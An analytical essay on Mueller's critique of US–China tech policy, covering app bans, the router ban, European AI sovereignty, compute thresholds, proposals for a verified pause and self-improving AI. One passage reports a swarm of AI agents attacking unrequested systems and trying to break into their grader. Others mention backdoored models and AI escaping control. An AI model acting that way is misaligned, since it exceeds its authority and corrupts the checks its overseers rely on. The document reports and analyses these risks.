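Mueller saw Washington's first attempt to ban the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat, in 2020, as an example of alignment, and remarked that the United States was "starting to look a lot like the Chinese". During the later campaign to force a sale of TikTok, he complained that the Justice Department had never made its goal clear. The deal of late 2025 gives this complaint some support. TikTok had already drawn up a plan to keep American data in the United States, but ByteDance still had to cut its stake to 19.9% and hand control of the algorithm and content decisions to an American-led joint venture. Those terms suggest that Washington cared about what Americans saw on TikTok as well as who held their data.

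OpenAI made a similar case against DeepSeek in March 2025. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, sent the White House proposals for its planned AI strategy and compared DeepSeek to Huawei. IGP responded that OpenAI wanted to ban Chinese models in every "Tier 1" country, the group with the freest access to American chips under a Biden-era rule. IGP was right that OpenAI wanted restrictions on Chinese AI, but it overstated what the company proposed for models. Lehane suggested that security requirements to protect American technology in those countries' data centres "could include" a ban on Chinese equipment and on models that "violate user privacy and create security risks". He separately asked Washington to coordinate "global bans" on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party.

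IGP's best point is that OpenAI confused a model with an app. Someone who uses DeepSeek's app sends each question to a company in China, where the authorities can demand the data. But DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights. A hospital in Ohio can download them and run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to DeepSeek. Lehane's privacy argument therefore applies to the app but not to the downloaded model. A ban on the model would also be hard to enforce. Mueller told Hendrix that DeepSeek was spreading regardless of governments' wishes because "anybody can copy it".

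Lehane also warned that Beijing could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and running a private copy does not remove this risk. A developer can train a model to write insecure code in certain circumstances, and a user who inspects the weights sees only billions of numbers. IGP's post does not address this risk. The risk is still a weak reason for a general ban, since Lehane limited his warning to critical infrastructure and other high-risk uses. He also proposed that the government check foreign models for back doors, which addresses the danger more directly than a ban.

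The two organisations disagree about whether the Chinese state subsidises DeepSeek, and neither cites evidence. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. That fits IGP's denial but does not rule out tax breaks or cheap public computing. Subsidies matter less than either side implies, because Chinese law on handing over data applies to companies with or without them.

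IGP also claims that no major breach attributed to China has relied on Chinese products. The best-known hacking campaigns fit this claim, since the hackers mostly exploited weaknesses in American products. But the claim leaves out smaller incidents. ByteDance admitted in December 2022 that employees had used TikTok data to try to find out who was leaking to journalists. This was not a national-security breach, but it was the kind of access that critics of TikTok had warned about. The record of past breaches is good evidence that Chinese products have not been the main problem so far, but weaker evidence that they never will be, especially in a war. A government that can get in through an unpatched American router has no reason to expose a Chinese company's product in peacetime, and it might keep that option for a crisis.

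OpenAI had a stronger complaint about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026), three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" on 8 September 2026. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competitors. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

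Even if the official is right, a ban on using Chinese models would not stop distillation. It happens when a Chinese lab queries an American model, so American companies have to detect it and close the accounts. OpenAI is also in an awkward position to complain, because Lehane's filing asked the government to protect AI companies' freedom to train on other people's copyrighted work. The dispute fits Mueller's paradox rather well, since a company that sells its model's answers worldwide will struggle to keep them from its rivals.

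### Manus

Manus, a startup from Wuhan, tried to escape this conflict by leaving China. In March 2025 it released an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as drafting reports and analysing stocks with little supervision. Chinese state media called the company "the next DeepSeek". In April the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested $75 million in it, despite US rules that restrict American investment in Chinese technology companies. Manus then closed its offices in Wuhan and Beijing, dismissed its Chinese employees apart from a core team, moved to Singapore and blocked users in China. Nine months after the agent's release, Meta agreed to buy the company for an estimated $2–3 billion.

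The Internet Governance Project calls this "identity engineering" in a post of that name. It argues that Washington keeps widening its definition of a Chinese company. The investment rules at first relied on fixed thresholds for ownership and voting rights, but the newer COINS Act also covers firms under Chinese "direction or control". IGP doubts that American regulators will ever accept such companies as non-Chinese. The Manus deal does little to support that doubt, since the firm attracted American investment and an American buyer. An official in Washington might count the deal as a success, because the rules pushed a promising company out of China.

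Beijing did not accept the company's change of identity either, and began to review whether the sale complied with Chinese export controls. IGP's broader concern is stronger here. Both governments claimed authority over the company because of its origins, even after it had moved, and a founder who satisfies one government may offend the other. This makes it harder for people to build a company across borders, whether or not either country becomes safer.

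### The router ban

In its reply to OpenAI, IGP had warned of a "slippery slope", and its prediction about home routers came true a year later. On 23 March 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new models of foreign-made consumer routers. It argued that insecure foreign routers were "enabling hackers to create massive networks" for espionage and other attacks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026).

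Mueller attacked the decision in the Internet Governance Project's *Fake cybersecurity* (2026). He accepts that Chinese state hackers hijacked thousands of routers, but points out that investigators found no back door installed by a manufacturer. The hackers exploited unpatched software, default passwords and settings that left devices open to the internet. One campaign, Volt Typhoon, targeted old routers from the American companies Cisco and Netgear that no longer received security updates. The ban leaves such devices in place and makes replacements scarcer. Mueller concludes that the ban is industrial policy in disguise, and notes that Netgear had lobbied Washington about competition with China.

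The ban is much wider than Mueller says. He describes it as covering devices from "foreign adversary" countries, mainly China, Russia and Iran. Baker McKenzie's *United States FCC adds foreign made routers to covered list* (2026) explains that it applies if any major stage of production, including design, takes place in any foreign country, unless the government grants an exemption. This wider scope helps his argument, because a fear of Chinese sabotage cannot explain a ban on routers from Germany or Taiwan. The FCC also guaranteed security updates for routers it had already approved only until 1 March 2027, and had not decided what would happen afterwards. If the updates stop, the policy will create more of the outdated devices that hackers prefer.

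Others have also criticized the FCC's router ban. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, considers the threat "very real" but calls the ban a "blunt instrument" that misses many of the devices most active in these attacks, such as smart-home gadgets. Wallsten (2026), in *The FCC Got the Router Ban Wrong. It Knew Better*, objects that the FCC invited no public comment and published no cost-benefit analysis. Mueller has long demanded this kind of evidence for security claims, and a government has little excuse for omitting it when the product is as ordinary as a router.

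The better argument for a ban is that router production is concentrated in China. Mueller reports that the FCC relied on a 2025 Commerce Department study, which found that 85% of the consumer router supply chain was in China and warned that a single malicious update could cut off American homes. He dismisses the study because past attacks did not work that way, but it was about what China might do in the future. The study would justify measures to spread production across more countries, but the ban discourages production in those countries too. Rules on passwords and updates for every manufacturer would deal with the known attacks. The Internet Policy Review's *The internet is breaking up* credits Europe with this general approach of applying obligations to all companies regardless of origin.

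IGP's slippery-slope prediction has held up fairly well. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) groups the router ban with similar action on foreign-made drones and a proposal on connected vehicles. Some of this was already under way when IGP wrote, because the Commerce Department had adopted a rule against Chinese technology in connected cars in January 2025. One restriction also does not have to cause the next, and a general turn to protectionism would explain a ban on all foreign routers better than fear of DeepSeek does. Still, anyone who proposes a narrow ban on Chinese AI models should now explain what would prevent it from expanding.

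### Sovereign AI and Europe's gigafactories

Sovereign AI is a country's effort to control its own AI models, chips or data centres. Europe has one of the most ambitious plans. In July 2026 the European Commission offered €10 billion of public money for seven AI "gigafactories" and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors, as McNeil (2026) reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. Each of these data centres would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, and together they would more than double the computing power of the 19 AI data centres the EU now supports.

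IGP has published little on such plans. In March 2026 its blog had one item tagged "digital sovereignty", a notice of an April 2025 debate between Mueller and four other scholars. The Internet Governance Project's *Digital sovereignty and the open internet* (2025) gave the debate's question as whether the various meanings of digital sovereignty are compatible with an open internet. Mueller gave his own answer a month later. When Hendrix suggested that AI would make governments want more control, he replied that AI "sort of erodes" sovereignty, because open models spread easily and AI depends on global infrastructure and data. He also predicted that Europe "is not going to get a EuroStack", a proposed set of European digital technologies from chips to AI, and that attempts to build one would encourage American tariffs and retaliation.

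His argument extends to the gigafactories, though he has not applied it to them. The chips will still be American, as Stan (2026) observed in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, so Europe would exchange some of its dependence on American cloud companies for dependence on American chip designers. The funding also looks insufficient. Only about €1 billion was firmly committed in July. At roughly $70,000 a chip, the price implied by ByteDance's project in Malaysia, the 700,000 chips for seven gigafactories would cost about $49 billion, more than the $34 billion that the Commission hopes to raise in total. *Understanding Digital Sovereignty in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* adds the general objection that countries waste money when they copy one another's infrastructure.

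Europe replies that dependence exposes it to coercion, and its best evidence is American export controls. The Biden-era rule that Lehane wanted to revise limited how many advanced chips many countries could buy, and put some EU members, including Poland, below the top tier. The Trump administration withdrew the rule, but Lehane's proposal would have made a country's place in the top tier depend on a commitment to use AI in line with principles "set out by the US government". The MATCH Act would put similar pressure on allies over chipmaking machines. Mueller objects to all these policies because they use trade as a weapon. But a European official who agrees with him still has good reason to want some protection while the policies last.

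Europeans who argue for digital sovereignty rarely ask for the exclusive control that Mueller's paradox rules out. The EU Institute for Security Studies, in *Autonomy through partnerships* (2026), links digital sovereignty with less exposure to outside pressure and argues that Europe needs foreign partners to achieve it. Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad (2026), in *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty*, define technological sovereignty as the ability to make meaningful choices without being locked into a supplier, and reject isolation. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, treats openness as one of the foundations of AI sovereignty. A country can pursue this kind of sovereignty and stay connected to the rest of the world. The drawback is that the term is vague. Huynh, in *Which AI sovereignty are you buying*, warns that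 it means "little enough to justify almost anything", and recommends asking what each purchase protects.

The gigafactories would protect Europe better against a cutoff of American cloud services than against a cutoff of chips. If Washington ordered an American cloud company to stop serving a European hospital, the service could end that day. If Washington stopped chip exports, the chips already installed in Europe would keep working, and it would perhaps be a few years before they fell badly behind. A European operator would also make it harder for American authorities to obtain data. These benefits are worthwhile for hospitals, courts and power grids, but Europe could get them without training models as large as those of American companies.

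Downloadable models may offer Europe cheaper protection. No foreign government can switch off a model that a European hospital already runs on its own machines, and the hospital can replace it when a better one appears. Mueller mentioned the spread of DeepSeek's models to show that borders do not work in AI, but because anyone can download them, they also give countries without a leading lab some of the independence they want. Many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, so a European government that joined an American ban on Chinese models would become more dependent on American suppliers.

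## What the critique implies for governing AI through computing power

Some people want to control chips because they fear advanced AI itself, whichever country builds it. They favour compute governance, which means monitoring or limiting AI development by tracking or restricting access to large amounts of computing power. Mueller objects to the most ambitious proposal of this kind, a global pause. He argues that rival states will not cooperate enough to make it work, and that if it did work, it would put computing everywhere under surveillance.

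### Why chips look like a good place to regulate

A group of researchers set out the standard case for compute governance in 2024. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but computing power comes from physical machines. A large cluster of chips is detectable because it fills a building and draws a lot of electricity. Computing power is excludable because a government can stop a shipment of chips. Few companies supply the best chips, so governments have few sellers to regulate. Computing power is also quantifiable. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times its number of weights times the number of tokens in its training text. Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations.

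Advocates have used these properties in different ways. Export controls deny chips to buyers because of their nationality. A reporting threshold lets developers train any model but requires them to tell the government about the largest ones. The Biden administration set such a threshold at 10²⁶ operations in 2023, and the Trump administration revoked it in 2025. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties starting at 10²⁵ operations.

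Location checks would show whether a chip has been smuggled. The Chip Security Act, which was moving through Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House. In one proposed method, a chip answers a coded message from a server whose position is known. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within ten milliseconds proves the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The most ambitious proposal is a verified pause, in which the leading developers in several countries stop or slow down together and check on one another.

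Mueller has directly attacked a pause, and IGP has attacked export controls. In a 2024 working paper, Mueller counts regulating cloud companies among the controls that "AI governance" presumes, and says that many proposals would centralise power to an extraordinary degree. Extending these arguments to reporting thresholds and location checks is largely a matter of inference.

### Whether the limits would have to cover all computing

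A rough calculation, made for this reference, tests Mueller's claim that governing AI means governing everything that computes. Suppose a data-centre chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and a training run makes use of 40% of that. Ten thousand such chips running for 90 days perform

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10,000 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

That exceeds the European threshold but is less than a third of 10²⁶. Reaching 10²⁶ in the same time would take about 32,000 chips. A single consumer device with a twentieth of the chip's speed would need more than 150,000 years to reach it.

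A rule aimed at training runs of 10²⁶ operations can therefore ignore phones, laptops and most company servers. It would concern the few organisations that own or rent tens of thousands of advanced chips. Their training would be hard to hide, because the largest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, as much as 80,000 households (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*). Mueller's framework is misleading on this point, because a regulator can act on one part of the digital ecosystem without controlling the rest.

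The threshold becomes less effective over time. Suppose that each year developers learn to get the same result with a third of the operations. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations takes less than 4 × 10²⁴, which about 1,200 chips can perform in 90 days. Far more organisations have 1,200 chips than have 32,000. A fixed threshold would still cover the leading labs, because they use the better methods on even larger clusters. But a government that wanted to prevent anyone from obtaining a particular dangerous ability would have to lower the threshold repeatedly, bringing more ordinary computing under supervision each time. Mueller's warning about surveillance applies much better to that aim than to monitoring the leading labs.

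Developers can also spread a training run over many places. Normally the chips in a run exchange results constantly over very fast links. Kryś and colleagues describe newer methods that reduce this traffic, often by as much as 500 times, so that ordinary internet connections may be enough. Startups have used these methods to train models with about 10 billion weights on chips in different continents, though models trained this way had performed worse than others of their size. Folding@home, a volunteer project for simulating proteins, had 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. That many of the consumer devices in the calculation above would reach 10²⁶ operations in about seven months if they worked together as efficiently as chips in a data centre, but home devices would be less efficient because they have less memory and slow connections. Kryś and colleagues still expect the leading developers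 to need vast numbers of chips and export controls to stay relevant.

A company can avoid a reporting rule more easily by dividing a run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small job. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes making cloud providers responsible for enforcement. They would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against violations. To catch a divided run, they would also have to share customer information with one another. A hospital or newspaper that rents computing power has good reason to dislike this, and Mueller's concern about centralised power seems justified here. A rule that covers only customers renting thousands of advanced chips would avoid most of the harm, but would also miss some divided runs.

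The critique applies only weakly to reporting thresholds, which do not require one state to trust another, cost little, and leave developers free to train and release models. Location checks are more doubtful. They would reveal where a chip is, but not whether a Chinese company such as ByteDance is renting it from abroad. Foreign buyers may also see a chip that reports its position to an American company as a kind of back door, like those Washington fears in Chinese routers. Still, the checks could catch smuggling without requiring supervision of ordinary devices.

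### A pause that rivals can verify

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. It feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

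Mueller replied that month on the blog of the Internet Governance Project, quoting his article in *Telecommunications Policy*. He argues that a moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply. The United States, China, Russia and others would not trust one another enough to stop, and would not want foreign inspectors to see their most advanced systems. The advantages of leading in AI would give each a strong incentive to defect. Even if the others detected a violation, they could not force a powerful state to comply. A pause that worked would require "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide".

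Anthropic concedes much of this. Favaro and Clark write that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. They reply that countries have built verification systems before, and cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the treaty and let each other's inspectors into their sites. Nobody could have forced either country to comply, and each did so partly because the other could start building missiles again. The treaty lasted three decades before ending in 2019, after Washington accused Russia of violating it. Mueller is right that nobody can enforce a pause against a great power, but an agreement can still be useful.

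His point about defection depends on what governments believe. If they think the winner of the race will control a powerful and obedient technology, they will cheat. If they think self-improving AI could escape the control of whoever builds it, winning is much less attractive, and each would rather stop as long as the others do. Verification could then solve most of the problem. So far neither Washington nor Beijing has behaved as if it holds the second view, but there has been some movement. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

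Mueller's best evidence comes from IGP's own experience. The group tried to promote a neutral international organisation to determine who was behind cyberattacks, and found that people knew what such a body would need to do but rival states would not commit to it. Anthropic's plan to research methods of verification does not address the states' unwillingness to commit. Chinese observers also have reason to doubt the company's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion.

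In a post for the Internet Governance Project (2026) that summer, Mueller traces this distrust to two narratives about AI. In one, AI may escape human control, so countries should work together to slow it down. In the other, the United States is in a race with China, so it should speed up and hold China back. He complains that the leading companies want to believe both. In July, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier". Mueller finds it "hard to imagine a more incoherent policy stance", noting that the effort would need the cooperation of China, which Anthropic wants to deny advanced chips.

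Seeking an agreement with China while restricting its access to chips makes the agreement harder to reach, but "incoherent" is too strong a word for combining the two policies. During the Cold War, the United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting its access to Western technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without giving up "the United States' lead in AI". A Chinese official could easily read this as a plan to keep China behind. In the second part of the essay, Amodei called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Export controls can work without China's trust, at least for a while, but they reduce the trust that a pause would need.

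Amodei has moved closer to Mueller on the idea of a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for speed limits instead. The calculation above suggests that such limits would need far fewer participants than "every firm in the computer industry", perhaps only a dozen or so companies and the governments that oversee them. Mueller's objections are very strong against a universal and lasting moratorium. A slowdown of a year or two among the few organisations with the largest clusters would still face the problem of trust, but it need not lead to worldwide surveillance of computing. The longer the slowdown lasted, the fewer chips a violator would need, and the more inspection would resemble the surveillance Mueller fears.

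### Review by the security agencies

In his reply to Anthropic, Mueller also warns against the "militarization of AI". President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two days before Anthropic's proposal. Under the order, federal agencies design a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency is among the officials involved in the review. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it is not intended to create a licensing system.

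On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models, barring foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Mueller says the department had done "exactly what the EO promised not to do". The executive order ruled out only a licensing system based on its own provisions, and the department instead used its separate power over exports. This distinction hardly matters to a customer who lost access, and the episode is good evidence that a voluntary arrangement with security agencies can become compulsory within days.

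Mueller cites as a precedent the government's decision in the 1970s to treat encryption as a weapon. He says it spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians to preserve its own ability to spy. That history is weak evidence about whether chip controls can work, because an encryption method is mathematics that anyone can carry across a border on a sheet of paper, while advanced chips come from only a few factories. It is more relevant to AI models, which people can copy, and to the question of whose interests a secret review will serve.

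The June order and the export controls on Claude show how an agency might misuse the information that compute governance would give it, although they are not examples of compute governance, since neither used a measure of computing power. Critics whom Mueller cites object that the order's review has no published criteria and no right of appeal. A law could require both and have developers report to a civilian agency. The danger Mueller describes is therefore a reason to write a reporting rule carefully, but only a weak argument against having one.

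Mueller prefers a third narrative, in which digital technology spreads around the world under the discipline of markets. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of Mueller's distrust of Anthropic but thinks a few unrestrained companies racing for customers are a "recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and objects to letting the industry police itself. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies signed a White House accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is also voluntary. Mueller prefers rules for particular uses of AI, which would apply mostly after release, while the proposals for a pause address dangers that could arise during development.

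### Whether self-improving AI is a special danger

Mueller has a low opinion of a pause partly because he thinks the danger is imaginary. In his 2024 white paper *The Myth of AGI*, he argues that three related fallacies lie behind the fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. The Internet Governance Project (2024) summarises two of them as the idea that a machine can have a general intelligence like a person's and the habit of attributing human qualities to machines. Mueller also rejects the belief that self-improving software would become all-powerful.

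Mueller's doubts about unlimited power are reasonable. A model needs chips, electricity and people to maintain them, and better software does not immediately produce more of any of these. Anthropic found that when Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck. He also argues in his reply that three years have passed since a well-known 2023 letter called for a pause, and "humans are still around". That is very weak evidence, because the warning was about systems more capable than those of 2023.

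The events of 2026 are harder to reconcile with Mueller's point about human qualities. Amodei describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that graded their performance. The damage was small. A program can do this without desires or a survival instinct if its training rewards results and it has enough skill to get them in unwanted ways. Mueller could reply that this is a cybersecurity problem, and in this case he would be right, but the incident shows that people can fear losing control of AI without committing the fallacy he identifies.

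There is also evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make a small AI training program run faster. In May 2025, its best model made the program run three times as fast on average. By April 2026, the figure was 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

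Claude's judgement has improved less. Anthropic asked its models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic said in its risk report for August that its research was significantly faster with AI but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A month later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer.

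Outsiders cannot easily judge between these descriptions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes how Anthropic converts faster work into faster progress, and guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough to double the overall pace. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that an extreme acceleration might be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. It also found that the evidence came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. This uncertainty is a reason to make reporting compulsory, even for someone who thinks Mueller is probably right.

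Full recursive self-improvement has not happened and may never happen, but Mueller's claim that it poses no special danger was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now. His own account of AI also gives regulators a reason to look at chips. He insists that AI software cannot do without the rest of the digital ecosystem, which means a government can slow it down by limiting the hardware. Anthropic expects that if AI does take over most of the research, the pace of progress will depend on the supply of computing power and on how efficiently developers use it.
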